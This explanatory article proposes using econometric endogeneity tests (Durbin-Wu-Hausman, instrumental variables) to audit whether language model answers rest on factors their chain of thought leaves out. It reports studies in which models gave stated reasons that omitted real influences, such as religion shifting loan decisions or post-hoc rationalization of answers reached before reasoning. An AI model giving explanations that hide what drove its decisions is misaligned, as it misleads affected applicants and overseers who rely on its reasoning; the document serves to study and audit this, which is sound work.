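# Endogeneity tests for undisclosed information use in language model answers

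## What it means for an answer to rest on undisclosed information

Many recent large language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers use this text to oversee models. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, looking for misbehaviour in the chain of thought can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and final outputs. This works only to the extent that the chain of thought includes the factors that influenced the answer.

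*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, screened synthetic loan applications. Two applications had identical finances and differed by one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A loan officer who saw only one of the explanations would have no reason to be suspicious, since debt is a good reason to turn down a loan.

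Economists face the same difficulty whenever they study people's choices from records, because an unrecorded factor may have influenced the outcome. Econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, has tests for such omitted influences. How well those tests apply to a language model's answers and stated reasons is an open question.

### Influence, omission and unfaithfulness

To say that the loan model's answer rests on undisclosed information is to claim that religion influenced the decision, that the explanation omits religion, and that this omission makes the explanation unfaithful, not just incomplete. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

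The evidence for influence is good. Arcuschin and colleagues gave the model 2,500 applications, each in a version that played up a minority religion and a version that played it down. The model approved the first version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net gain of about 92 loans. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The p-value they report implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped between the two versions, about 220 in favour of the minority-religion applicant and 130 against. The evidence is much stronger for the decisions as a whole than for any single applicant, since a model's answers can vary from one run to the next and some of those pairs would probably have flipped anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave open whether the factor behind it was a proper one to consider, so the result is not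 yet a claim of unfairness.

Deciding whether an explanation omits a factor requires a coding rule. Models often restate the application before they assess it, so the word "Hindu" may appear in the text even when the explanation doesn't verbalize religion, meaning cite it as something that influenced the answer. The loan study's rule follows this distinction, except that an explanation that dismisses religion as "not a factor" still counts as having verbalized it. This exception is generous to the model, since denying a real influence is arguably worse than not mentioning it.

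Under that rule, religion came up as a reason in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. This was below the researchers' 30% threshold, so they classed religion as unverbalized. A hidden factor, meaning information that influences the answer without the explanation citing it as a reason, is therefore usually hidden in most responses but not all. It can also be hidden in one model and disclosed in another. In a hiring task, Spanish-language ability raised the rate at which QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked candidates for interview by 4 points, mostly without the model mentioning it. The researchers excluded the same factor for the other six models in the study because those models cited it too often for it to count as undisclosed.

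Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Unfaithfulness is the hardest charge to prove because every explanation leaves something out. The loan decision also depended on the application being in a language the model can process, but omitting that would not make the explanation unfaithful. An omission on its own shows only that the explanation is incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output, and treats faithfulness as a separate property that its scores do not capture. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a chain of thought that asserts a wrong cause from one that omits an important part of the decision. In the second case, the text may contain nothing false, but a reader still could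 not use it to predict what the model will do.

Arcuschin and colleagues are stricter, and count any systematic influence that goes uncited as unfaithful reasoning. Whether that standard is fair depends on the explanation's purpose. If a lender gives the explanation as its grounds for a rejection, omitting a factor with a 3.7-point effect misleads the applicant, even if the remarks about debt are true. The religion pair also provides stronger evidence than the omission. The same ratio was decisive in one explanation and outweighed in the other, although the finances were identical, so the stated reason cannot account for the difference between the two decisions. That difference came from either the religion sentence or chance variation between runs, and chance is an unlikely explanation over 2,500 pairs.

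A geography question isolates the problem further because it has a right answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and the sample explanation they print is based on the hemispheres. When they swapped the two names, the correct answer became yes, but the model still said no in 126 of 200 runs. The printed explanation for that answer leaves out the hemispheres and rejects the comparison on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The order of the names seems to have changed the answer, but the explanations never mentioned it.

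Across 4,834 pairs of such questions, the share that met the researchers' criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for the best model to about 13% for the worst. They measured what they call behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning is consistent with the answers across matched prompts. They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a true account of the internal computation, since a model that passes the check could still be leaving things out.

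### Where the hidden factor comes from

A hint in the prompt is the easiest hidden factor to study. Researchers plant it themselves, for example by adding a remark that an expert favours answer B, so they know it is there and can remove it. *Would this change your answer?* notes that most of the literature on faithfulness gets its ground truth this way, using one known cue and looking for one predefined behaviour.

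Personal attributes such as religion, gender or ethnicity are harder to isolate. They are linked to other details in the application, so it is difficult to rewrite a file and change only one of them. The loan study used another language model to rewrite the files, which occasionally produced unlikely applicants. The applicant in its lead example has a Hispanic-coded name and a Hindu affiliation. In the results, a reaction to this unusual combination would look the same as a reaction to the religion. The researchers filtered the rewritten files for quality and acknowledge that the filter has limits.

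The undisclosed information can also be an outcome the model memorized in training. A model asked to forecast whether a company's shares will rise in a month that its training text already covers may draw on the known result while offering a plausible analysis of earnings and interest rates as its explanation. The hidden factor is then in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in the prompt, so an investigator cannot delete it like a sentence. Methods that edit the input are least effective in this case, and a statistical test that does not require anyone to observe or change the hidden factor would be most valuable.

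These omissions may not involve concealment, because a model generates its chain of thought one word fragment at a time, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that every influence on the answer will appear in the text. In the geography study, Arcuschin and colleagues found signs that the lean towards yes or no was already partly present in the model's internal state before the reasoning began, which would fit a model that reaches its conclusion early and produces reasons for it afterwards. They also concede a more innocent possibility, that the reversed wording changes which facts the model recalls and so leads to a different answer.

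Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on how fragile this kind of oversight may be, describes one way this could happen. Developers often train a model to give final answers that score well with a second model, which stands in for human preferences. Largely the same weights may produce both the answer and the reasoning before it, so training the answer could also change the reasoning, even if no one scores the reasoning. Whether the omission was deliberate or accidental makes little difference to the applicant whose loan depended on an uncited sentence, but it matters to an auditor, because a test can detect an omitted influence without showing that the model lied.

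### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

A chain of thought can be necessary for solving a task and still not contain all the information that went into the answer, as Arcuschin and colleagues note. So even when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its working, the text may omit important steps. The difficulty of such tasks has given some assurance that those steps are in the text, but that assurance is weakening.

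The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

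Three weeks earlier, Jeffrey Wang and other OpenAI researchers had traced the ability to reason without a chain of thought in part to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Developers want better prediction anyway, so the trend is unlikely to reverse by itself. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and urges all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

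Neither report shows that models now leave out more of what influences their answers. Models that can reason without writing it down may not do so habitually, and OpenAI calls its own measures imperfect proxies. But readers can now infer less from a long, sensible explanation. Written reasoning was probably never a safeguard in loan screening, since a model hardly needs pages of it to approve or reject an application.

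### Regression, endogeneity and instruments

Now give the loan records to an auditor who cannot rerun the model. The auditor has a pile of decisions with their explanations, and codes two things for each: whether the model approved the loan, and whether the explanation cited debt as a problem. The second is a stated reason, turned into a variable that is either 0 or 1. A regression is an equation, fitted to data, that relates an outcome to one or more explanatory variables:

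approval = a + b × (debt cited) + error

Here *a* is the approval rate when the explanation does not cite debt, and *b* is how much that rate differs when it does. The error term stands for everything else that affected the decision. The chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it, so citing debt can itself affect the decision, and the auditor would like *b* to measure that effect.

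Suppose that in truth citing debt lowers the chance of approval by 20 points. Suppose also that a hidden factor raises the chance by 30 points and, in addition, makes the explanation less likely to bring up debt. With 200 invented applications, the full picture might be this:

| Applications | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden factor, debt not cited | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| No hidden factor, debt cited | 60 | 18 (30%) |
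| Hidden factor, debt not cited | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Hidden factor, debt cited | 20 | 12 (60%) |

The auditor does not know which applications have the hidden factor, so can only pool the rows. The model approved 30 of 80 applications (37.5%) where the explanation cited debt and 84 of 120 (70%) where it did not. The regression therefore estimates *b* at −32.5 points, when the true effect is −20. The other 12.5 points come from the hidden factor, which was more common among the applications where the explanation did not cite debt.

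Economists call this endogeneity, meaning that the explanatory variable is correlated with the error term, which contains the influences on the outcome that the regression leaves out. An econometric test looks for endogeneity as a sign of undisclosed information, but the sign is imperfect. If the hidden factor had been equally common whether or not the explanation cited debt, the regression would have returned exactly −20 and there would have been no endogeneity, even though the hidden factor still moved approvals by 30 points. Endogeneity can also appear without an undisclosed factor such as religion, if the model's answer comes first and shapes its stated reasons, or if whoever codes the explanations makes errors.

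The auditor's problem is that they have only last year's decisions, so they can observe but not intervene. They have to take the records as they are, including which cases happen to cite debt. Intervening means setting a variable oneself, ideally at random, so that it cannot be correlated with anything else. Arcuschin and colleagues intervened on religion by rewriting the applications, which is why they can say that it had an effect.

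An instrument is a way to get some of the benefit of an intervention without full control. Suppose a company wants to know whether going to the gym lowers blood pressure. Comparing employees who go with those who don't would be misleading, because the ones who go were probably healthier to begin with. Suppose, though, that the company once raffled off free gym passes, and that 50% of the winners go to the gym, compared with 30% of the losers. The winners' blood pressure is 1 point lower on average. The raffle sent an extra 20 people in every 100 to the gym. If it affected blood pressure in no other way, those 20 account for the whole difference, so going to the gym lowered their blood pressure by an average of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points each.

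The raffle works as an instrument because it shifts gym-going, is random, and affects blood pressure only through gym-going. Economists call the last condition the exclusion restriction, and it is usually the one that causes problems. If the pass had come with a free course on healthy eating, the 5-point estimate would be wrong, and the calculation would not show the error.

For the loan model, an instrument would be something as good as random that changes how likely the explanation is to cite debt and affects the decision in no other way. With a sound instrument and enough records, the auditor could get close to the true −20 without learning what the hidden factor was. The ordinary regression would still give −32.5. A gap between the two estimates is a sign that the regression left something out, although it does not reveal whether that was religion. The auditor can use the Durbin-Wu-Hausman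 test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

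## Running a Durbin-Wu-Hausman test on answers and stated reasons

James Durbin, De-Min Wu and Jerry Hausman published versions of the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test in 1954, 1973 and 1978. Economists use it on questions such as how much education raises earnings, where talent or family background may affect both. No published study appears to have run it on a language model's stated reasons. This use is a proposal, and nobody yet knows how often it would catch a real omission.

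A few studies come close to this test. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, inject random errors into a chain of thought and call them an instrumental variable for judging whether each step follows from the last. But they compute how often a model prefers its original continuation to a corrupted one, without two-stage estimation or a test for endogeneity. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the factors that explanations cite with the factors that move the answer. An auditor wants this comparison, but the method relies on editing the question. Sheth, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IV Co-Scientist*, instead ask whether language models can suggest instruments for research on other subjects.

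### The procedure

Suppose an auditor has 400 loan files. For each one, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a creditworthiness score, *y*, instead of a yes or no.

The auditor first codes the stated reason, *s*, for example how heavily the reasoning relies on the applicant's steady income, from not at all to decisively. The coder should not see the score, which could influence the code, and should read only text that came before the answer, since a later explanation cannot have affected it. The regression also needs variables for every other reason the model cites and for the recorded facts behind the reasons, such as the income itself. Anything left out goes into the error term, where the test cannot distinguish a factor the model openly discussed from one it never mentioned. The example below assumes that the auditor has taken these steps and that only *s* remains.

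The test also requires an instrument, *z*. This example uses the layout of the loan files because it is easy to picture. Suppose the lender's software put the income details at the top of a random half of the files (*z* = 1) and at the bottom of the rest (*z* = −1), and that the reasoning relied more on income when it came first. The layout is a valid instrument only if it affected the score in no other way. That is a strong assumption, since swapping two place names was apparently enough to change Gemini's answers about geography.

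The auditor then estimates the effect of *s* on *y* twice, once with an ordinary regression of *y* on *s* and once with two-stage least squares. In the first stage, the auditor regresses *s* on *z* and keeps the predicted values, which are the part of *s* that the layout explains. In the second stage, the auditor regresses *y* on those predicted values. Because the layout was random, the predicted values have no systematic link to any hidden factor, so hidden factors do not bias the second-stage slope. With one instrument and one stated reason, this slope equals the effect of *z* on *y* divided by the effect of *z* on *s*, as in the gym example.

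In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran both stages on search models, which rank documents, to test whether they give higher relevance scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. A document's content could affect both its perplexity and its relevance, so a simple comparison would mislead. Their instrument was whether a document was the human original or a language model's rewrite of it, assuming that rewriting lowers perplexity without changing the meaning. Across six models and three document collections, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, and ten of those were statistically significant. The estimation they describe ends there because they wanted to measure the effect itself. A Durbin-Wu-Hausman test would also check whether ordinary regression gives a different estimate.

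For that comparison, Hausman's statistic is

H = (b_IV − b_OLS)² / (Var(b_IV) − Var(b_OLS))

where b_OLS is the ordinary estimate, b_IV is the instrumental one, and Var is the square of an estimate's standard error. Subtracting the variances looks odd, since the variance of a difference between two unrelated quantities is their sum. But these two estimates use the same data. If there is no endogeneity, and the errors are equally variable across files, the instrumental estimate amounts to the ordinary one plus some unrelated noise. The subtraction leaves the variance of that noise.

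Without endogeneity, the test statistic H follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An auditor testing several suspect stated reasons at once needs at least as many instruments as reasons, and the degrees of freedom equal the number of reasons.

### A worked example

Suppose the following equations describe what happened in the 400 files:

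y = 1.0s + 0.5u + e

s = 0.5z + 0.6u + v

The hidden factor *u* raises the score directly and also makes the reasoning rely more on income. The terms *e* and *v* are random noise. Every variable has a mean of zero. The variances of *z*, *u*, *s* and *e* are all 1, and *z*, *u*, *e* and *v* are independent of one another. The true effect of the stated reason is 1.0, but the auditor sees only *y*, *s* and *z*.

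As the sample grows, the ordinary regression estimate tends to 1.30. When *s* is one unit higher, *u* is on average 0.6 higher, so the estimate exceeds the true effect of 1.00 by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The instrumental estimate tends to 1.00, because moving *z* by one unit moves *s* and *y* by 0.5 each, and 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.00.

To test whether the gap of 0.30 could be chance, we divide its square by its variance. The scores have a variance of 1.16 around the ordinary regression line, so the variance of the ordinary estimate is 1.16 ÷ 400, or 0.0029. The instrumental estimate uses only the quarter of the variation in *s* that comes from *z*, so its variance is four times as large, or 0.0116. The variance of the gap is the difference between these, 0.0087, which gives a standard error of about 0.093. H is therefore 0.30² ÷ 0.0087, or 10.3. Without endogeneity, a value that large would occur by chance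 only slightly more than once in a thousand tests.

These are the values the estimates converge to. Estimates from actual samples of 400 would vary around them, and in some samples the statistic would be below 3.84.

Software may report a slightly different H, depending on how it estimates the error variance. The residual variance is 1.25 for the instrumental estimate and 1.16 for the ordinary one. Using 1.25 throughout gives an H of 9.6, while Hausman's original version, which uses each estimate's own variance, gives 9.4. *Exogeneity tests, incomplete models, weak identification and non-Gaussian distributions* (Doko Tchatoka and Dufour, 2016) sets out eight exogeneity statistics, including these two and the one used above. The choice doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could in a borderline case, so the auditor should choose a version before seeing the results.

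It is also better to let software handle the two stages together than to run two separate regressions by hand. The manual method gives the right slope but the wrong standard error, because the second regression calculates its residuals from the predicted values of *s* instead of the actual ones. In this example, the standard error would be 0.16 instead of the correct 0.11.

### Getting the same result from one regression

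The auditor can also run the test without computing H. After regressing *s* on *z*, the auditor takes the residual, which is the part of *s* that the layout does not explain, and adds it to the ordinary regression:

y = b × s + a × residual + error

The residual contains any influence of the hidden factor on *s*. If the residual still helps to predict the score once *s* is in the equation, something that affected the stated reason also affected the score other than through *s*. In the example, the residual has a variance of 0.75 and a covariance of 0.30 with the omitted influences on the score, so *a* tends to 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40. Its standard error is 0.123, which gives a ratio of 3.25. The square of that ratio is about 10.5, close to the value of H. The coefficient on *s* becomes 1.00, the same as the instrumental estimate.

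Doko Tchatoka and Dufour point out that this form lets us treat endogeneity as an omitted-variable problem. This suits an audit of explanations, because the auditor's concern is that the stated reasons leave something out.

Stater and Hoag (2023), in *Including the Instruments in the Regression is the Hausman Test*, describe an even simpler version, which is to add the instrument itself to the ordinary regression. In the example, the result tends to

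y = 1.4s − 0.2z + error

The coefficient on *z* and its standard error are both half the size of the residual's, so their ratio is again 3.25, apart from the sign. With one instrument for one stated reason, the two regressions always give the same test statistic.

*z* can have a coefficient even though a valid instrument affects the score only through *s*. Suppose the reasoning for two files relies equally on income, but one file has the income details at the top and the other has them at the bottom. The layout didn't raise the second file's reliance on income, so its *u* is probably higher, and a higher *u* also means a higher score. For a given *s*, a higher *z* therefore predicts a lower score. The auditor should ignore the coefficient of 1.4 on *s* because it is further from the truth than the ordinary estimate.

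The regression forms also suit real audit data better than Hausman's formula. If the answer is coded as 1 for approve and 0 for reject, the errors vary more for some files than for others. If the auditor runs each file several times, the runs are not independent. Standard corrections exist for both problems, and Stater and Hoag show that their shortcut still matches the residual form with these corrections.

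### Blind spots and false alarms

The gap between the estimates equals the effect of the hidden factor on the answer multiplied by that factor's association with the stated reason. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. An effect of 1.0 and an association of 0.3 would give the same gap, so its size is a poor guide to how much the hidden factor mattered. The table shows the example under different assumptions. H is the test statistic for 400 files if both estimates exactly equal the values they tend toward.

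| Situation | Ordinary estimate | Instrumental estimate | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor associated with *s* | 1.30 | 1.00 | 10.3 |
| Hidden factor unrelated to *s* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| No hidden factor, errors in coding *s* | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.2 |
| Hidden factor associated with *s*, errors in coding *s* | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Prior leaning, *s* has no effect on the answer | 0.30 | 0.00 | 10.3 |

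The test cannot detect a hidden factor that is unrelated to *s*. *Walk the Talk?* gives a possible example. A model choosing between two job candidates preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender. After *Walk the Talk?* swapped the candidates' genders, the model still preferred the woman 70% of the time, for the same kinds of reasons. If the stated reasons do not vary with gender, an endogeneity test cannot detect gender's effect on the choice, however strong that effect is.

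This limitation is serious because explanations that look the same whatever the hidden factor are also the hardest to detect by reading. The test is better suited to rationalization, where the hidden factor changes both the answer and the reasons, as seems to happen with the two loan applications with different religious affiliations.

Hidden factors can also cancel each other out. Suppose two factors both raise the score, but one makes the reasoning rely more on income and the other makes it rely less. If they are equally strong, the gap is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.

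A low H is weak evidence that nothing is missing. In *You Can’t Test for Exogeneity*, the economist Marc Bellemare complains that researchers often run this test hoping for a null result, then present it as proof that their regression was fine. He argues that one would expect a failure to reject most of the time anyway, and that researchers learn "not much" from the test if their instrument violates the exclusion restriction. A developer that wanted to certify its model's explanations would also be tempted to present a null result as proof.

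Coding errors can produce the opposite mistake. In the third row of the table there is no hidden factor, but the coder's errors add random noise with a variance of 0.25 to *s*. The coded variable has a variance of 1.25, while its covariance with the score is still 1, so the ordinary regression estimate tends to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80. The instrumental estimate stays at 1.00 because the layout is unrelated to the coder's errors. H comes to 4.2, just over the 5% threshold. More data makes the problem worse, and with 4,000 files H would be about 42.

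The direction of the gap is a clue to its cause, because random coding errors pull the ordinary estimate towards zero and the hidden factor in this example pushes it away from zero. But other hidden factors can also pull the estimate towards zero. The two problems can also nearly cancel, as in the fourth row, where the auditor finds nothing despite a substantial hidden factor and careless coding.

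Yes-or-no codes are more awkward because coding errors bias the instrumental estimate too. Suppose citing debt lowers the chance of approval by 20 points and there is no hidden factor. Half of the explanations cite debt, half don't, and the coder mislabels one in ten of each half. Ordinary regression then tends to −16 points and the instrumental estimate to −25, a 9-point gap caused entirely by the coding errors. Before running the test, an auditor should have a second person independently code a sample of the explanations to see how often the two coders disagree.

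Even with perfect coding, the two estimates may differ because they apply to different files. As Bellemare explains, ordinary regression covers the whole sample, while the instrumental estimate covers only the cases that respond to the instrument. Suppose relying on income is worth 1.5 points in half of the files and 0.5 in the others, and the layout changes the reasoning only in the first half. Ordinary regression then tends to the average of 1.0 and the instrumental estimate to 1.5, again with no hidden factor. This seems quite likely with language models, since a change of layout probably matters more in borderline files than in clear ones.

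### Reasons that follow from a prior leaning

If a model leans towards an answer before it writes any reasoning, the algebra is the same, with *u* standing for that leaning. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the stated reason has no effect on the score. Ordinary regression still gives an estimated effect of 0.30, and H is again 10.3. The instrumental estimate is more informative than the test here, because a value near zero suggests that the stated reason made no difference.

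There is good evidence that models can lean toward an answer before they start reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before the reasoning began. They tested five small open models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Given one case that ended in yes and one that ended in no, the classifier could tell which was which more than 90% of the time on most tasks. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most, it did so 69% to 88% of the time.

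They then pushed the models' internal activity in the direction the classifier had found. This often flipped the answer, and the reasoning sometimes included invented facts that supported the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In the equations, *u* stands for this kind of leaning, which can change both the answer and the reasons given for it.

Cox and colleagues got few flips when they repeated the exercise on a reasoning model. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models that were deciding whether to use a software tool. They could often detect the decision before the reasoning began, and intervening on it changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The chain of thought often rationalized the change instead of resisting it. By July, *Committed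 Before Reasoning* (2026) took it as established that models encode answers before they write their reasoning.

However, a prior leaning need not involve undisclosed information. A model might quickly arrive at the score that income and debt justify, then write an explanation that cites both. The test could reject even though the explanation includes everything that mattered. An auditor with access to the model's internals could add the classifier's reading to the regression as another variable. If the gap closed, a leaning would probably explain the gap, but the auditor would still have to find out where the leaning came from.

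### When endogeneity can arise

Whether there is endogeneity to find depends on what differs between the observations. Across 200 runs of the same model on one unchanged loan file, the applicant's religion stays the same. Anything the model memorized in training and its leaning when the reasoning starts are also constant, so the runs differ only by chance.

A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) by giving every possible token a probability and drawing one at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a causal model in which each draw has its own noise, independent of the prompt and of the noise in every other draw. So with the full prompt fixed, the noise in the reasoning is unrelated to the noise in the answer, and it can affect the answer only through the reasoning text. A regression that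 captured everything in that text would therefore have no endogeneity.

Holding the prompt fixed also keeps the test from detecting the influence the auditor is looking for, because a factor that is the same in every run cannot be correlated with the stated reason. To find an influence of religion, the auditor has to compare files in which religion differs.

Endogeneity can still arise with a fixed prompt, because no auditor captures everything in the text. Suppose that in some runs the reasoning begins with praise for the applicant's savings, includes more discussion of income than in other runs, and ends with a higher score. If the auditor codes only income, the savings go into the error term and the test may reject, even though the reasoning disclosed them.

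Comparing different prompts brings in the influences that the test is meant to detect, along with others that it is not. A prompt can affect an answer without going through the reasoning, and how much it does so varies by task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. On addition problems, putting mistakes into the reasoning only cut accuracy from 78% to 76%, but adding a line to the prompt that suggested a wrong answer cut it to 23%. They concluded that the prompt was a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, and that the reasoning did not affect the answer. On school maths word problems, however, mistakes in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, and the suggestion made no difference. An auditor should therefore not assume that a result on one task carries over to another, even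 for the same model.

Changing one detail in a prompt can change what a model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products. At higher prices, the model also assumed the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. Its simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, but the roughly 1,000 people they surveyed were less willing to buy at higher prices. Gui and Toubia describe the problem as endogeneity. In a loan audit, a request for a larger loan might lead the model to assume a wealthier applicant, and that assumption could affect both the reasoning and the score.

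Spelling out the missing details helps, but Gui and Toubia found that it also makes those details artificially prominent in the model's decision. They prefer to tell the model how the experiment works. This may be fine for simulating shoppers, but in an audit it could change the behaviour being audited.

An auditor who can rerun the model can also test for endogeneity without an instrument. They could run each of many files several times and estimate the slope of *y* on *s* in two ways, by comparing runs of the same file and by pooling all the runs. In the worked example, if *e* and *v* are the chance differences between runs, the slope within files tends to 1.00, because *u* does not vary within a file. The pooled slope tends to 1.30. A gap between the two slopes suggests that the regression omits something that differs from file to file. Comparing the slopes is also a Hausman test, in a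 form that economists use for repeated observations of the same people. Bellemare, who objects to the usual version, used this one on an experiment in which people played 20 rounds of a game. The auditor would not need to know what *u* is or remove it from the prompt, so the test could be useful for memorized outcomes. It can still mislead if the auditor did not code something relevant in the reasoning or left recorded facts out of the regression.

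This test assumes that the auditor can read the model's reasoning. Several AI companies show users only a summary of it, often written by another model. The summary may omit reasons that were in the original, and if such omissions are random, they act like coding errors. Omissions that depend on the answer cause a worse problem. Suppose there is no hidden factor, but the summary overemphasises reasons that fit the decision, so that its emphasis on income rises by 0.2 for each extra point of score. The true effect is 1.00, but ordinary regression then tends to 0.95 and the instrumental estimate, which is supposed to correct the error, tends to 0.83. An auditor who gets a rejection from summaries should ask for the original reasoning before blaming the model.

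## Choosing an instrument and checking that it is valid

The worked example assumed that the layout of the loan files was a valid instrument. A real auditor has to justify that assumption without relying on the test's output, because an invalid instrument can produce the same H as a valid one.

### The four conditions

In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) explains the conditions with an experiment in which researchers sent a random selection of doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. Among the 2,861 patients, 30.8% of those whose doctor received the letter got the vaccine, compared with 18.9% of the others. In the letter group, 7.8% went to hospital with flu, compared with 9.3% in the other group. If the letter worked only through the vaccine, then the vaccine lowered the risk of a hospital visit by about 12.5 percentage points (1.5 ÷ 11.9) for patients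 who got it because of the letter. The standard error is 9 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

For the calculation to work, the letter must change how many people get vaccinated (relevance), which anyone can check in the data. The letter must go to doctors chosen as good as randomly (independence), and it must affect hospital visits only through the vaccine (exclusion). If the vaccine helps some patients more than others, the letter must also not cause anyone to skip a vaccine they would otherwise have had (monotonicity).

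Randomizing an instrument secures independence but does not guarantee exclusion. A doctor who received the letter might also have told patients to avoid crowds, which would have kept some of them out of hospital without any vaccine. Imbens notes that a study's design guarantees exclusion only in double-blind placebo trials, where nobody can react to the treatment assignment because nobody knows who received what. An auditor cannot blind a language model to a change in its prompt, since the model has to read the prompt to do the task.

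Monotonicity is also a less safe assumption for prompts than for letters. Imbens gives the example of two officials who screen applicants for a programme and interpret its criteria slightly differently. Even if one is stricter on average, each would probably admit some people the other would reject. Prompt edits seem closer to this case. Suppose that, in every 100 loan files, an edit makes the explanation start citing debt in 30 and stop citing it in 10. Citing debt lowers the chance of approval by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 60 in the second. On average, the edit then removes six approvals in the first group and adds six in the second. The instrumental estimate is zero, even though citing debt lowers the chance of approval in all 40 files.

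### Candidate instruments

Most candidate instruments are changes to the prompt. Their weakness is that the prompt is still part of the model's input when it answers, so they can affect the answer even if the reasoning stays the same word for word.

A randomly altered figure, such as the applicant's income, can be a flawed instrument even though the reasoning will probably mention it. The figure is also evidence, and the model can use it in the score without giving it the same weight in the text. Altering it can also change how the model fills in details that the prompt leaves blank. When Gui and Toubia asked the model for such details in the shopping study, a higher price also led to more days until the product expired. These side effects can be hard to predict. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk can change the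 colour of phone case that the model picks.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, propose a way to look for such side effects. They had language models play people discussing a book or film with an AI agent that was either positive or negative about it. They asked the simulated people about things that the conversation could not have changed in real people, such as their race, citizenship and whether they had already heard of the title. The answers often differed between the two conditions, although two of the smaller models showed very little difference in the film version.

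A loan auditor could adapt this by asking the model to guess the applicant's occupation after reading each version of a file. If it guesses "self-employed" for 40% of the files with one figure and 25% with the other, the edit has changed what the model infers about occupation as well as the figure. A small difference can arise by chance, so the auditor needs enough runs to rule that out. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the edit changed nothing else, because the question may be about the wrong attribute. For some models that Lin and colleagues tested on books, the demographic answers hardly changed even though other results indicated a problem.

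Paraphrasing the file keeps the facts the same but can change the impression they make. A model may take a polished application as a sign of an educated applicant and score it higher without saying so. So for loans, it would not be enough to assume, as *Perplexity Trap* does, that rewriting preserves meaning. There is also little reason to expect one wording to increase reliance on income in every file, which puts both relevance and monotonicity in doubt.

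Reordering the evidence is more attractive than altering a figure because it adds no information. However, the order may affect how much weight the model gives to income when it produces the score, apart from any effect on how much the reasoning discusses income.

Randomly supplied documents should shift the reasoning more. The auditor could add an employer's letter to half of the files and code whether the explanation relies on steady income. But a letter also has a tone and a letterhead, and its presence may suggest a well-organized applicant. In a forecasting task, a supplied news article might reveal the date and so help the model recall what happened next. Any of these could change the answer without changing the reason the auditor coded.

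The sampling seed is the number that initializes the random draws a model uses to pick its words. It does not change the prompt and is unrelated to the applicant, so independence is not a concern. Relevance is a problem because a given seed might produce more discussion of income in one file and less in the next, with no consistent direction across files. The seed also changes all of the reasoning, so it can affect the answer through any part that the auditor did not code. If the same stream of draws continues into the answer, the seed also affects the answer directly, but the auditor can prevent this by using a fresh seed for the answer.

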